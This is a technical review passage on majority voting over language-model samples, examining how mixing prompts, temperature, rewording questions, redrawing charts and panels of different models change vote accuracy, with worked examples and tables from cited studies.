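Changing the temperature, prompt or model changes the distribution of answers. If a program divides its chains among several prompts or models, it samples from the average of their distributions, and with enough chains the vote returns the most common answer in that average. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* proves this for voters that are randomly varied versions of one system. Added diversity therefore helps a large vote only if it makes the correct answer more common than any wrong answer.

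Suppose A is correct in the ten-chain example and has a true probability of 0.6. A second prompt favours B, and the program gives each prompt half of the chains.

| Prompt | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Winner of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.17 | A |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.27 | B |
| Half each | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2.60 | B |

The mixture is more diverse than either prompt alone, and it turns a correct vote into a wrong one.

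Mixing prompts can also correct a vote that every prompt gets wrong on its own. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 under each of two prompts, but the first prompt leads to one wrong answer half the time and the second leads to a different wrong answer half the time. With either prompt alone, the wrong answer wins the vote. In an equal mixture, each wrong answer has a probability of 0.25 and the correct answer wins, although no single chain is more accurate. This is the best case for varying prompts and models, and it requires that they lead to different wrong answers.

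### How temperature changes the winner

If a model gives its answer immediately as a single token, temperature cannot change the winner of a large vote, because the highest-scoring token stays the most probable at every temperature. When the model reasons first, many texts can lead to the same answer, and temperature can change how the answers rank.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model starts with one faulty method 30% of the time and with each of seven sound methods 10% of the time. The sound methods together produce the correct answer 70% of the time, so the majority vote is right. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling them to sum to 1, which gives the faulty method a weight of 0.09 and the seven sound methods a combined weight of 0.07. The correct answer's share falls to 44%, and the vote is wrong. The higher temperature helps here because more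 methods lead to the correct answer, as Wang and colleagues hypothesised when they introduced self-consistency.

Too much randomness ruins the reasoning. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As the temperature rose, a question's success rate nearly always either fell from 100%, if the greedy answer was right, or rose from zero to a single peak and then fell, if the greedy answer was wrong.

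A majority vote can become more accurate even as individual samples become less accurate, provided the most common wrong answer loses a larger share of the samples than the correct answer does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*. As the temperature rose from 0.1, single samples became less accurate, but votes with enough samples for the result to stabilize became more accurate. The best temperature for these votes was often near 1.0.

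The best temperature was lower when there were fewer samples. Higher temperatures usually narrow the gap between the top two answers. By the Hoeffding bound, cutting that gap from 0.3 to 0.1 multiplies the number of samples needed by nine. A higher temperature may therefore make the correct answer the most common one but leave the gap too narrow for a few samples to identify it reliably.

Li and colleagues used this trade-off to adjust the temperature during sampling. Their program lowers it by 0.1 when the top two answers are close and raises it by 0.1 when the top answer is well ahead. The method mostly protects against a poor choice of starting temperature. With 40 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, it raised average accuracy over ten starting temperatures from 51.8% to 53.2%, but accuracy at the best starting temperature rose only from 54.9% to 55.1%.

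Other experiments show smaller or mixed effects. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a model that fills in text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed the accuracy of a ten-sample vote from 77.1% to 78.3% on GSM8K, from 40.1% to 39.5% on MATH and from 59.0% to 58.7% on TruthfulQA.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found that raising the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0 increased coverage but didn't change voting accuracy, because the extra variety went to wrong answers. Their prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, so the model chose its answer within a few tokens, where temperature does little to change how the answers rank.

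The higher temperature also lowered the between-question correlation, which sounds like an improvement. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, with two possible answers, unlimited voting can change average accuracy $\mu$ by at most

$$2\mu(1-\mu)(1-r_b),$$

where $r_b$ is the between-question correlation. At 60% accuracy, the limit is 9.6 percentage points for a correlation of 0.8 and 24 points for 0.5. But the change can go in either direction, so a lower correlation makes room for a larger gain or a larger loss.

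For chains that reason before answering, the evidence supports temperatures up to about 1.0 when there are enough samples, and lower ones when there are few. The best temperature varies between models. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) estimates it without an answer key by measuring token entropy, which is how unpredictable the model's tokens are, at each temperature. As temperature increases, entropy rises slowly at first and then much faster, and the method picks the temperature where the rise begins to accelerate.

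Methods that need only one correct sample tolerate more randomness. *CarBoN* (2025), which uses a scoring model to pick the best sample, found that higher temperatures worked better with larger sampling budgets and on harder problems. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that increasing the samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at one temperature solved no more AIME 2025 problems, while sampling at several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems (6.67%). Orly and colleagues found that the best mix of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for some numbers of samples, but by much less if the single temperature suited the number of samples. These gains are all in coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, so they do not show that a vote would improve.

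### Different strategies for different voters

Nitarach's entry to AIMO 3 tested whether majority voting improves when the attempts follow different strategies. The competition set 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, to be solved in five hours on one graphics processor. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made up to eight attempts at each problem at a temperature of 1.0 and could run Python code. The program stopped once four attempts agreed and gave more weight in the vote to attempts with low entropy.

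In the baseline, all eight attempts used the same general prompt. In other versions, some or all of the attempts used prompts with instructions to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

| General | Small cases | Backwards | Classify | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
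| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 36 |

Two of the three mixtures scored slightly above the baseline, although Nitarach concludes that performance falls steadily as diversity rises. The baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so one run of each mixture is not enough to establish a small gain or loss. A single run of a fifth strategy, writing code first, would have been misleading, since it solved 41 problems on its first run, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

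Nitarach suggests that the alternative prompts lowered the accuracy of each attempt by more than their variety could make up for. This is plausible, since each of the three strategies in the table scored below the general prompt when used alone. The four prompts solved an average of 37.8 problems when used separately, and the equal mixture solved 38, so mixing itself seems to have had no effect. However, Nitarach gives accuracy per attempt only for each model, not each prompt, so the size of the loss is unknown. The measured correlations don't help either, because their formula gives the same negative values regardless of how the votes depend on one another.

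Nitarach also tried the equal mixture at a temperature of 0.5, where varied prompts should have had more opportunity to help. The mixture solved 36 problems and the general prompt solved 38, though each figure again comes from one run.

The choice of model made a much clearer difference. With the same eight attempts, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved an average of 31.0 problems over three runs, 8.3 fewer than the larger model. Its accuracy per attempt was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the larger model. Giving it 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, because each attempt had less time and accuracy per attempt fell to 0.52.

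Model capability therefore mattered more than any prompt in this competition. Varied prompts could still help in other settings, since Nitarach had no alternative that was clearly as good as the original. Varied approaches did help in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where they did not make individual answers less accurate. That experiment compared them with votes that all followed one plan, whereas Nitarach's baseline already let the model choose its method on each attempt, so the extra prompts had less to add.

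### Asking the same question another way

A program can also vary the question without telling the model which method to use. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) does this when the votes on a question remain unstable. The model rewords the question once, without changing its meaning or correct answer, and solves the new version. If an error depends on the original wording, more samples from that wording will keep repeating it, but a new version may avoid it.

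This idea is hard to test because a model may change a question's meaning when it rewords it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, avoid the problem by varying the appearance of charts and keeping the question's wording fixed. Their program draws the same data in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting software, colours and fonts. The correct answer stays the same because it depends only on the data.

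They compared a vote over eight drawings with a vote over eight samples from one drawing, using 1,050 questions for each of three models that can read images. (For numerical answers, they took the median instead of a vote.)

| Model | One drawing, one answer | One drawing, eight samples | Eight drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
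| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

Redrawing the chart eight times gained 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points over sampling eight answers from the same drawing. Resampling hardly helped, evidently because some errors depended on the chart's appearance, which stayed the same. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the model used greedy decoding for the drawings and a temperature of 0.7 for the samples.

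The choice of features the program varied mattered more than their number. Switching between two plotting libraries raised the rate at which answers disagreed by 10.2 percentage points above the background level. Varying bar labels raised it by 4.3 points and varying bar orientation by 1.9. No other feature had a detectable effect, so eight images that differed only in colour would have provided almost no useful diversity.

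These results concern small models reading charts, and errors on text questions may depend less on how the question is presented. In the tests by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova and by Ding described earlier, some wrong answers stayed the same under every change of wording, so rewording cannot correct them.

### Errors that different models share

One reason to vary the model rather than the prompt is that different models might make more varied mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two wrong answers matched.

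| Leaderboard | Models | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce a panel's errors but increase the share that the models have in common.

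Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors, because models that make the same common mistake will choose the same wrong option. Errors in the answer key would also raise the measured rate of shared errors, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same error. This would happen most often with accurate models.

Ding also found that, for the two smaller sizes in each family, GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict from how often each model chose each answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

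### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. The models read pairs of sentences and judged how they were related, such as whether the first implied the second. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets and took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. In a fourth task, the models chose the better of two AI responses.

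| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The effective numbers come from the usual formula for correlated votes. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so even an unlimited panel with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

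This correlation is measured across items, so it includes the effect of some items being hard for all the judges. Kohli tried to remove that effect by sorting items by how much the human labellers disagreed, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated panels on MNLI. Human disagreement is an incomplete measure of difficulty for a model, because an item can be clear to people and still mislead most models. The judges answered separately, so two effective votes means that their errors fell largely on the same items, which limits how well one model can correct another.

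Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Each test made the same change for every judge, so the results show that the overlap does not depend on one prompt, but not what happens when judges get different prompts.

Judges from different companies were still correlated. The average correlation was about 0.39 between model families, compared with 0.44 within them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel, apart from one unstable method that helped on one task and hurt on another.

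Panels look worse when compared with their best judge than with a typical one. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, which is 4.5 points below the panel's accuracy. Identifying the best judge requires labelled examples.

### Independence or a stronger model

A panel of models can beat a single model because its members make different mistakes or because one member is better. Suppose three models each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. A vote over repeated samples from one model is then right 60% of the time, however many samples are taken. If the models' errors are independent across questions, a vote among all three is right 64.8% of the time, and this gain comes entirely from independence. Replacing one of them with a model that is right 90% of the time raises the vote to 79.2%. Most of the increase from 60% then comes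 from the stronger model, which would score 90% alone.

In *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) found only marginal gains from voting across models that classified financial news, and inferred that the models were not independent. Their theorem also assumes that the models are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly, so the gains could instead have been small because one of those assumptions was false.

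Fortuna and Bertalanič compared panels of different models with their average and strongest members. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 39.8% together, 7.8 points above their average but 2.5 points below the best of them. A stronger panel of five scored 83.2%, 22.1 points above its average member but 3.6 points below its best, GPT-OSS-20B. Combining models that made different errors helped, but giving the weaker models equal votes lowered accuracy by more.

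Adding weaker models can also lower quality when a model merges several responses into one instead of counting votes. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) compared merging responses from six different models with merging repeated responses from the strongest one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to general instructions with those of a reference model, the six-model mixture had a win rate of 59.1%, and the strongest model's repeated responses had one of 65.7%.

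The best evidence for agreement across models comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer determined which candidate to return. The last column shows how often all four models gave the same wrong answer.

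| Benchmark | Ordinary vote | Agreement across models | Perfect choice | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

The table alone does not separate the effect of independence from the effect of model strength, because the panel adds three other models. When the panel answered AIME 2024 directly, it scored 70.0%, while a perfect choice among Qwen's 12 candidates would have scored 56.7%. The other models evidently solved problems that Qwen had missed in all 12 attempts.

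Liu therefore also compared panels of the same size whose members were equally accurate. A panel of different models was still more accurate than repeated samples from one model, and four models beat 32 samples from one. This is good evidence that combining models that make different errors improves accuracy, beyond the benefit of adding a better model.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the largest gain in the table comes from six of them. The GPQA-Diamond scores are also surprisingly low for such large models. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B got at least half its samples right on 53% of the same questions, even with reasoning off. Cut-off responses or errors in reading the answers may therefore have affected Liu's comparison.

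The fair comparison for a panel of models is the same number of samples from its strongest member. If labelled questions show that one model is far more accurate than the rest, adding the others' votes may lower accuracy. A panel is more useful when the models are about equally accurate, or when nobody knows which is best, provided they do not favour the same wrong answers.
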